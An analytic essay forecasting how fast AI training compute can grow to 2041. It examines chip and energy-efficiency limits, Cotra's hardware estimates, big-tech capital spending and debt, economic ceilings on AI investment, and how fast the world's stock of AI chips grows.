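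Progress in recent products has been slow. The densest chips hold only about 35 per cent more transistors per unit area than Apple's M1 did in 2020. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did not shrink SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself, between its 5-nanometre generation and its main 3-nanometre process. TSMC and Intel both claim an improvement of just under 20 per cent for the next generation.

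TSMC has given targets for one later generation, A14, which it announced in 2025 for production in 2028. It promised about 20 per cent more logic density than its 2-nanometre process and up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. If a similar step followed every three years until 2041, five steps would multiply density by about 2.5 and operations per joule by about 6. A sixfold gain over 15 years means a doubling time of 5.8 years, so any faster progress would have to come mostly from better chip design.

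### Larger packages, specialised circuits and memory

The H100's chip measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia therefore joined two chips of about that size in each Blackwell package. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 (208 billion against 80 billion) and about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed, so its average transistor does no more 16-bit arithmetic than the H100's did in 2022. Packages can keep growing, but each additional chip costs money, so this raises speed per package much more than speed per dollar.

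Specialised circuits have, in theory, more room left to improve. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves about a tenfold overhead for control, data movement and other functions. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that specialised chips made with an old 12-nanometre process can outperform 7- and 5-nanometre technology on deep-learning tasks. Specialised chips are less flexible, however, and one built closely around today's models could lose much of its value if model designs change.

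Shorter number formats save energy as well as time, because the work in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, but little of this gain is left.

Slow memory could limit the benefit of faster arithmetic units. If computing speed keeps doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every four, as they did up to 2023, a chip in 2041 will have to reuse each number it fetches from memory about seven times as often as now to keep its arithmetic units equally busy. Main memory chips (DRAM) have recently doubled in density only about once a decade. Manufacturers plan to build memory cells in several layers, which could make density grow considerably faster, but they have not yet demonstrated this at scale.

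### A model in which progress stops around 2033

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to estimate when these limits would end progress in GPUs. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two variables, the number of cores (the units that work in parallel) and the process size (the generation's label in nanometres), explain 95 per cent of the variation in speed:

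**speed ∝ cores^0.92 × process size^−0.40**

Doubling the number of cores is associated with 1.9 times the speed, and halving the process size with 1.3 times. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years.

The model extends the trends in process size and core count until each reaches a limit. Process size stops falling between about 0.7 nanometres, not much wider than a silicon atom, and 3 nanometres. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors per core, down to about 600,000, roughly the lowest number in any past GPU. In 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the size limit and 2033 for the core limit. Progress ended between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

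These speeds are for 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary circuits. The model is hard to test against newer chips because it leaves out matrix units, which is where Nvidia put the extra transistors. Blackwell Ultra reaches 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary circuits, just below the bottom of the predicted range. That is only 20 per cent faster than the H100 of three years earlier, whereas the model's trend for leading GPUs implies that speed should have more than doubled. If matrix units remained 31 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as ordinary circuits are with 32-bit numbers, the ceiling would correspond to about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or between 1.2 and 12 times the speed of Blackwell Ultra.

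The dates depend heavily on the model treating the generation label as a physical size. Real features on chips labelled 1.5 nanometres will still be many times larger than that, so manufacturers could continue past that point. The model also assumes that manufacturers won't stack transistors in three dimensions. The 2021 essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argued that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. When its author checked his predictions four years later, he considered stacking too speculative to judge.

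The ceiling does not translate directly into a price either. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too difficult to predict, as they explain in the discussion under *Predicting GPU performance* on the forum LessWrong. Their text gives a figure of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this appears to be a mistake. A GPU at the ceiling would perform that many operations in total over three years, so the figure is right only if the GPU costs one dollar. At $30,000, it would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

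### How much more efficient chips can become

Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations per joule that present technology could achieve, by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)**

They gave each quantity a plausible range. For example, they assumed that an operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches and that the voltage is between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then drew values at random from these ranges many times, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16, because a 16-bit multiplication takes more work, gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹².

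The estimate's standard deviation is about a factor of five in either direction. The central estimate, a 200-fold gain, is 7.7 doublings. GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, so counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the estimated limit around 2043. If the true limit is five times lower, they would reach it around 2037. The limit may not stop progress before 2041, but improvement could slow well before then as further efficiency gains become harder to find.

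Progress since then has been roughly on trend. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* estimates that 16-bit and 8-bit operations per joule have increased about 2.9-fold since late 2021, a doubling time of 2.6 years. The essayist got this rough figure from an AI model.

The physical minimum is much further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erasures per 8-bit operation and calculates a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times its figure for today's chips. The central estimate of the limit for present technology is about 25,000 times lower, because transistors need 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to store a bit reliably, circuits switch many more than ten transistors per operation,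 and the wires use energy too. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, but it would require very different chips.

Energy efficiency matters for the budget because power-related costs don't fall when chips become cheaper. In the ownership calculation for an H100, electricity and the building make up $0.41 of the $1.42 per hour, and both depend mainly on how much power the chip draws. Even if everything else were free, a dollar would buy only 3.5 times as many operations as it does now. Any larger gain requires more operations per joule. The table assumes that electricity and building prices stay the same.

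| Operations per joule double every | Gain in operations per joule over 15 years | Maximum gain in FLOP per dollar, with free chips | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | 76× | 260× | 1.9 years |
| 2.7 years | 47× | 160× | 2.0 years |
| 4 years | 13× | 47× | 2.7 years |
| 5.8 years | 6× | 21× | 3.4 years |

Chips will never be free, so actual doubling times must be longer than those in the last column. If efficiency gains slow to one doubling every four years, FLOP per dollar cannot keep doubling every 2.5 years until 2041, however cheap the hardware becomes. At the present rate of efficiency gains, a two-year doubling time is just out of reach.

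### The research behind each doubling

Chip makers kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had some 43 years earlier, in the early 1970s. If density doubled every two years, each doubling took on average about 14 per cent more research effort than the one before.

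Suppose the same relation holds from 2026 and the next doubling takes two years. If research effort stays constant, the following doublings take 2.3 years, 2.6 years, and so on. The table shows the results for this and other assumptions about effort.

| Research effort from 2026 to 2041 | Doublings in 15 years | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.4 | 2.8 years |
| Grows 7% a year, as in the past | 7.5 | 2.0 years |
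| Doubles at once, then stays constant | 8.6 | 1.8 years |
| Rises tenfold at once, then stays constant | 18 | 0.8 years |

If the next doubling takes 2.5 years instead, constant effort gives an average of 3.2 years. Chip sales pay for the research, so whether effort stays constant depends largely on them. Sales of AI chips are growing fast enough for now to support much larger research budgets, but if growth in AI spending stops in the early 2030s, growth in research may stop too. The relation comes from data on density, so it is only a rough guide to speed per dollar.

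AI systems could supply the extra effort. Forethought describes a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run better AI. But the last row of the table can't be taken literally, because 18 doublings would be a 300,000-fold gain, and the limit on efficiency gains in present technology is 200-fold. Adding researchers, human or artificial, also can't much shorten the time a factory needs to test a new process. AI will probably help with circuit layout and specialised designs sooner than with new materials or lithography machines, because developers can test layouts and designs mostly in software.

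### Cotra's 144-fold gain

Cotra's 2020 report instead listed improvements that engineers could plausibly make over the following 20 years or so. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises them as a combined gain of 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144, which is 7.2 doublings, or one every 2.8 years. The last column of the table gives rough guesses at how much of each gain remains for 2026 to 2041.

| Source of gain | Cotra's factor | Progress so far | Guess for 2026 to 2041 |
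|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | Density up about 35% since 2020 | 2.3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 | About fourfold per transistor, including the move to 8-bit numbers | 2 |
| Research costs spread over longer product cycles | 2 | Little | 1.3 |
| Chips that stay in use for longer | 2 | Some | 1.3 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 | Little | 1.5 |
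| Product | 144 | | about 12 |

Transistors are about on schedule. A threefold gain over 20 years works out to 32 per cent over five years, and the remaining 15 years at that rate would bring a further 2.3-fold gain.

Cotra's reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which has 21 billion transistors. The H100 performs about twice as many 16-bit operations per transistor as the V100, and using 8-bit numbers doubles that again. Most of the sixfold gain from chip design may already be in use, since Blackwell did not improve on the H100's operations per transistor. The guess that design will yield another factor of two assumes that designers can remove some of the H100's tenfold overhead.

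The factors for research costs and longer use depend on progress slowing down. If new chips arrive less often, manufacturers can spread their research costs over more sales, and owners have less reason to replace the chips they have. Neither effect looks large enough to double FLOP per dollar. Nvidia pays for its research out of its gross margin, and even if that margin fell to zero, a dollar would buy only about 1.5 times as many operations. In the H100 calculation, extending a chip's working life from five years to ten raises FLOP per dollar by about a third. Extending it from three years to ten would raise it by four-fifths.

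Economies of scale have not yet made chips cheaper, because demand has grown faster than supply. A factor of 1.5 is based on the assumption that competition and routine improvements will eventually lower the cost of servers, networks and memory.

The remaining gains multiply to about 12, which would mean a doubling time of 4.2 years. This probably underestimates progress, because the list includes only improvements that someone can already name. Cotra made the same allowance when she forecast a million-fold gain by 2100, partly from technologies that nobody had yet developed. She also called her hardware forecast the least robust part of her report, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares it with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

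### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

Forecasters in the tournament who expected cheaper computing mentioned optical and quantum computing, three-dimensional circuits and reversible computing. Any of these would need to leave the laboratory soon to affect training in 2041. A new kind of chip competes with decades of investment in factories, tools and software for the existing kind, and at first it would probably be worse and more expensive. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reviews its author's 2021 essay and concludes that the essay gave too much weight to new technologies. Little more had been heard of several promising kinds of memory, and the industry had mostly solved its problems in the most ordinary way available. Three-dimensional versions of present memory and logic are therefore more likely to improve chips in time than a new physical principle.

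Those who expected slower progress mentioned physical limits, the rising difficulty of research, and a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war would probably delay chip production by years and raise prices far more than the current shortage has. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues more generally that every industry eventually finds the cheapest way to make its product, after which costs stop falling. That is plausible for chips too, but we can't tell from this argument whether it will happen in the 2030s or much later.

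People have also predicted the end of Moore's law too early many times. Engineers have repeatedly found new sources of gains as old ones ran out, most recently matrix units and larger packages when transistor improvement slowed. This record deserves some weight in a forecast, though some of the gains from these latest replacements were one-off.

### A range for 2026 to 2041

The past doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years for speed per dollar is probably too fast for the next 15 years. It is based partly on the period when designers added matrix units, and it leaves out the cost of power, which will be a rising share of total costs if chips' price per FLOP falls faster than their energy use per FLOP. Cotra's list gives 2.8 years, and assuming constant research effort gives about 2.8 to 3.2 years. A central estimate of three years for FLOP per dollar best fits this evidence.

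A doubling time of 2.2 years is more defensible than two years as the fast end of the range. It would require a 113-fold gain, which is possible only if operations per joule keep doubling at least every 2.7 years or so and hardware also becomes much cheaper. AI-assisted design could make this happen.

If chip progress plateaued, the doubling time would be at the slow end of the range. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's model gives 2033 as the median date for the end of progress. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.5 years until then, it would grow sevenfold. Longer use of chips and lower margins could then multiply that by about 1.7, for a total gain of 12 times and an average doubling time of 4.2 years. Extending the range to 4.5 years leaves some room for lasting price increases.

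| Case | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.2 years | 113× |
| Central | 3 years | 32× |
| Slow | 4.5 years | 10× |

These figures assume a fixed number format and a constant share of peak speed. They do not account for a major war or a new kind of computer, either of which could move the result outside the range.

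## How much money could be spent

If FLOP per dollar grows only 32-fold by 2041, any larger gain in training compute has to come from bigger budgets. Most of the money first appears as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply.

### Spending in 2026

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The table also shows each company's free cash flow (the cash its business brings in minus capex), taken from a Financial Times analysis reported by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lost $900 billion of market value because of AI").

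| Company | Capex, third quarter | Planned capex for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $79 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26 billion |

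None of the four reports how much of its capex is for AI. The Swiss bank UBS puts AI capex at $1 trillion in 2026 and attributes 80 per cent of it, or $800 billion, to these companies and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Including the $88 billion that SpaceX plans to invest this year, the five companies' total capex is about $820 billion, so UBS must be counting nearly all of it as AI. That share is too high, because Amazon's cloud division accounted for only 65 per cent of the company's capex in the third quarter. If the rest went on warehouses and other non-cloud spending, AI's share of the four companies' capex would be at most about 90 per cent, and lower still because their cloud data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing.

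US output is about $32 trillion a year and world output about $120 trillion. The four companies' plans come to 2.3 per cent of US output and 0.6 per cent of world output, and UBS's $1 trillion comes to about 3 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Some of the spending happens outside the US, and in its work on data centre investment Epoch AI assumes a US share of 70 per cent for networking equipment, in line with where the largest cloud companies invest. Applying that share to UBS's total gives $700 billion, or 2.2 per cent of US output.

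National statistics give a lower figure for an earlier date. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), estimates that US spending on data centres and chip factories reached 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025. The four companies' capex has nearly doubled since then, from $257 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $497 billion in the same months of 2026, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* ("They spent a fortune on AI").

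Most forecasters expect another large rise in 2027 and much slower growth afterwards. JPMorgan expects AI-related capex of $1.4 trillion in 2027 and little growth in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau*. The bank also expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on data centres between 2027 and 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, which implies no overall growth after 2027 if both figures cover the same spending. UBS forecasts $1.4 trillion for 2027 and $1.5 trillion for 2028.

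Forecasts for 2027 differ partly because they cover different companies. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the five largest US cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* ("AI giants' spending set to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027"). The market researcher TrendForce also includes four Chinese companies and expects more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

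These forecasters have commercial interests in the boom. Banks earn fees when AI companies sell bonds and shares, and TrendForce sells research to the chip industry. The companies also announce their plans partly for investors. SpaceX, for example, says it will spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2026 figure.

### Ceilings from the size of the economy

Cotra's 2020 report capped spending on a single training run at 1 per cent of the output of the largest national economy. If the US economy grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation, its output will be about $35 trillion in 2030 and $42 trillion in 2040, in 2026 dollars. Under Cotra's cap, spending on one run could then reach $350 billion in 2030 and $420 billion in 2040.

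If the recent trend continues, the cost of a training run will reach this ceiling of $350 billion in the early 2030s. Growth of 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in early 2023 would reach it in mid-2030, and growth of 2.4-fold a year in 2033. But if a run takes only a tenth of a developer's yearly chip time, as GPT-4.5 probably did, a developer would need $3.5 trillion of computing a year for a $350 billion run, more than twice the capex JPMorgan expects from the whole industry in 2027. The 1 per cent rule therefore gives too high a figure for 2030, unless developers concentrate their spending on one run far more than they do now.

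Past investment booms provide a ceiling for the industry's total spending. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports calculations by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School. Investment in US railways averaged 2.24 per cent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, and investment in telecoms and fibre averaged 1.10 per cent from 1996 to 2003. In his central scenario, US spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63 per cent of GDP through 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total from 2025. He warns that he compiled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock.

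AI spending has already reached the railway average, at 2.2 per cent of US output, and is twice the telecoms average. Aldasoro and colleagues found that investment rose more than five times as much relative to GDP during Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom as in the AI boom. They made that comparison when AI stood at about 1 per cent of GDP. A ceiling of 5 per cent of GDP therefore has precedents, though neither is encouraging for investors, and Japan's boom ended in a long slump.

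If we assume that 70 per cent of the spending is in the United States, the railway share gives world totals of $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.4 trillion in 2040, and a 5 per cent share gives $2.5 trillion and $3.0 trillion.

### Cash flow, borrowing and revenue

Until recently, the largest buyers paid for their data centres out of profits. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144 billion more than the companies spent on capex. A year later, the surplus was $1.3 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, on which they spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

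Further growth will need outside money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and have a negative cash flow of $163 billion. This implies that their operations will bring in about $1 trillion. JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise about $545 billion of debt that year: $450 billion in investment-grade bonds, $65 billion in riskier debt and about $30 billion in securitised products. The cash and the debt add up to roughly $1.5 trillion, if shareholders receive nothing. If that sum grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it reaches $1.8 trillion in 2030 and $2.9 trillion in 2040.

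JPMorgan thinks borrowing on this scale brings debt markets close to their capacity, so the debt part may not grow that fast. The companies have also already committed much of their future cash. The rating agency Moody's estimates that in mid-2026 the five largest had about $770 billion of debt and $2.8 trillion of other commitments, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had yet to begin, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Moody's, whose income comes largely from the companies it rates, nevertheless thinks most of them can take on more debt.

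In the long run, revenue from customers has to cover the cost of the equipment. Goldman Sachs' strategists say that the five cloud companies need about $300 billion a year of AI revenue to break even. This appears to be the annual revenue needed to recover one year's investment. Suppose a company spends $1.2 trillion, two-thirds of it on chips that last five years and one-third on buildings and power supply that last 15. To earn a 10 per cent return, it has to take in about $264 billion a year. If it invests the same amount every year, by the fifth year it needs about $1.3 trillion a year, not counting electricity and staff.

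Figures from a different team at Goldman Sachs support this. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) describe a scenario in which yearly AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. In that scenario, chip depreciation alone costs the owners $921 billion in 2031 if chips last five years, or $728 billion if they last seven. They derive the scenario from analysts' expectations of Nvidia's sales and present it as a way to test assumptions, not as a forecast.

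After accounting for returns, buildings and running costs, new investment can take perhaps half of AI revenue in the long run. If world output grows at 3 per cent a year and customers spend 1 per cent of it on AI in 2030 and 3 per cent in 2040, revenue will be $1.35 trillion in 2030 and $5.4 trillion in 2040. That would support capex of $0.7 trillion and $2.7 trillion. The two spending shares are guesses, and this is the least certain of the ceilings.

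| Basis for the ceiling | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 1% of US output, for one training run | $0.35 trillion | $0.42 trillion |
| Telecoms boom, 1.10% of US output | $0.5 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Railway boom, 2.24% | $1.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Largest foreign booms, 5% | $2.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion |
| Cash flow and borrowing | $1.8 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Half of AI revenue | $0.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

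All rows but the first show the whole industry's capex for one year, in 2026 dollars. Spending has already passed the telecoms ceiling, and 2026 spending also exceeds the level that the revenue assumption would support in 2030, so investors are paying well in advance of income. They can do this for some years, but not until 2040. If AI does not change economic growth, about $1.5 trillion in 2030 and $2.5 trillion in 2040 are reasonable central figures.

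### How long the leading developers can outgrow the industry

A developer can keep increasing its compute after total spending slows, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. OpenAI had 1.7 million and Anthropic probably had a million or more, which together made up perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the total. xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, but both also use their chips for other work, such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements.

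The world's stock tripled in 2025, which was slower than OpenAI's fourfold growth. If growth rates stay constant, the time it takes a developer, or a group of them, to reach a given share is

**years = ln(final share / starting share) / ln(developers' growth / world growth)**

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined share of 20 per cent, which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent within five. The next table includes this example and several others.

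| Starting share | Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Epoch AI's example) | 4× | 3× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4× | 3× | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 10% (one developer) | 4× | 3× | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 40% (five developers) | 4× | 3× | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 3.5× | 3× | 5.9 | 9.0 |

The growth rates matter more than the starting share. Lowering world growth from threefold to 2.5-fold brings the 80 per cent mark forward by almost two years, while starting at 15 per cent instead of 20 delays it by only one. It is hard to imagine OpenAI and Anthropic holding 80 per cent while Google and Meta compete with them and own a third of the chips. Other users hold much of the rest under long contracts. The two companies could buy some of these users out, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, but it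 would be expensive. A limit of 50 per cent is more realistic, and in Epoch AI's example they would reach it in early 2029.

From then on, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the industry. If FLOP per dollar doubles every three years, it rises 1.26-fold a year, so spending has to grow 3.2-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.26) for compute purchases to grow fourfold. Starting from $1.4 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $45 trillion in 2030, a third of world output. Slower growth in compute also runs into the limits of the economy, but later.

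| Growth of compute purchases per year | Growth of spending needed | Years for spending to rise from $1.4 trillion to $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| 3× | 2.4× | 1.9 |
| 2× | 1.6× | 3.5 |
| 1.5× | 1.2× | 9.2 |

Seven trillion dollars is about 5 per cent of world output in 2030 and far above every ceiling in the earlier table. Even if purchases doubled each year, the doubling would therefore have to end by about 2031. Epoch AI concludes that the present scaling of compute can't continue unless the world economy changes fundamentally, and the arithmetic supports this under any reasonable shares and growth rates.

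If spending stopped growing, growth in the total computing power of installed chips would slow gradually. For several years, each year's purchases would add much more computing power than owners removed by retiring old chips. After that, the total would grow at the same rate as FLOP per dollar, doubling about every three years.

Developers' plans suggest that spending is not yet close to its limit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. OpenAI forecasts data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute will grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

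### If AI speeds up economic growth

Every ceiling that depends on national output rises if AI makes the economy grow faster. If world growth jumped from 3 to 10 per cent a year in 2030, output in 2040 would be 1.9 times as large as otherwise, and so would a ceiling set as a fixed share of it. Training budgets have recently grown by more than that in a single year. For the ceiling in 2040 to be ten times as high as otherwise, the economy would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year through the 2030s. Faster growth could also persuade investors to put a larger share of output into AI, which might matter more at first.

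The best evidence for this case is the growth in AI revenue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and approached $45 billion by May. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud division could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. He was defending the company's spending plans, but the division's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $184 billion a year, and two years of 40 per cent growth would raise that to about $360 billion.

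Revenue shows that customers want AI, but not that the whole economy will grow faster. Economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect US growth to slow from 2.6 per cent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent in 2027, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). One reason they give is that growth in AI investment will pass its peak.

Even the building boom adds less to US growth than its size suggests. Investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But much of the equipment comes from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI imports subtracted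 about as much from third-quarter growth as AI investment added.

Higher spending has also pushed up prices. The National Memo's opinion article *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at a yearly rate of 13 per cent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. It also cites reports that companies in parts of the country can't find enough construction workers. A budget that doubles while prices rise by 13 per cent buys only about 1.8 times as much.

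So far, the evidence for much faster economic growth is weak. That could change by the 2030s if AI systems take over a large part of human work, and a forecaster who expects this should use a higher ceiling. The effect would have to begin almost immediately to make much difference by 2030.

### If returns disappoint

Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent on the day after its third-quarter results, wiping out $500 billion of market value, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, calls that day the worst trading day in the company's history. AI spending was not the only cause, as slower growth in Google's search business also contributed to the fall. Amazon's shares lost about 7 per cent, while Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, gained about 4 per cent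 in late trading.

Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics projects that AI investment will fall by about 10 per cent in 2028, according to 文馨 (2026) in *算力狂欢的"倒计时"，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* ("The countdown for the computing boom"). Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' capital spending to keep rising that year, but by only 12 per cent. In China, Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres.

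Debt could make a decline worse. Aldasoro and colleagues found that loans to AI companies from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. The funds charge AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, which suggests that they see average risk, while share prices imply exceptional future profits, so either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits. GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the earlier booms covered in the bulletin. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to GDP.

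UBS considers delays to some projects and mergers among smaller cloud companies more likely than a general collapse. These smaller companies depend most on borrowed money, but they account for only about 8 per cent of UBS's estimate of AI capital spending. UBS would change its view if AI developers' revenue growth slowed sharply, if cloud companies' machines stood idle more often, or if cheaper AI failed to attract enough extra use.

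A moderate decline in spending would hurt compute less than share prices. If spending falls by 10 per cent in 2028 while FLOP per dollar rises by 26 per cent, the industry still buys 13 per cent more computing power than the year before. If spending halves and stays there, the industry reaches each level of annual computing purchases about three years later than it otherwise would have.

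## Chips, memory, electricity and building time

A company can spend its budget on computing power only if manufacturers can make the chips and builders can house and power them. By the end of 2025, customers had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that available capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the total, and Google's and Amazon's make up most of the rest.

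### Why growth in the stock will slow

Sales of new computing power rose roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips add up to 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. Most of that increase came from the H100 itself.

How fast the stock grows in a year depends on how sales compare with what already exists:

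**growth of the stock = 1 + computing power sold in the year / stock at the start of the year**

These figures leave out retired chips. The stock tripled in 2025, so buyers acquired about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, buyers will add another 33 million in 2026 and the stock will grow by a factor of 2.7. The factor will fall to 2.6 in 2027 and keep falling towards 2.5. The 3.3-fold rate reflects 2023, when sales rose sharply and few AI chips existed, and it can't last unless sales growth speeds up again.

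| Growth in sales per year | Growth of stock in 2026 | Growth of stock in 2028 | Stock at end of 2030, in H100-equivalents | Largest run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.7× | 2.5× | 2.2 billion | 1.4 × 10³⁰ |
| 2× | 2.3× | 2.1× | 850 million | 5.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.5× | 2.0× | 1.6× | 280 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |
| None | 1.7× | 1.3× | 87 million | 5.7 × 10²⁸ |

The last column assumes that the leading developer has a quarter of the world's chips and uses a third of them for one training run, lasting 8.6 months at 35 per cent utilisation. The run would therefore use one-twelfth of the world's chips. This is a generous assumption, since GPT-6 Astra's GPUs made up little more than 1 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

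The scenario in the first row is also unaffordable. A GB200 system costs about $20,000 per H100-equivalent, based on its ownership cost relative to the H100's. Even if that price halves every three years, the 1.3 billion H100-equivalents sold in 2030 would cost about $8 trillion.

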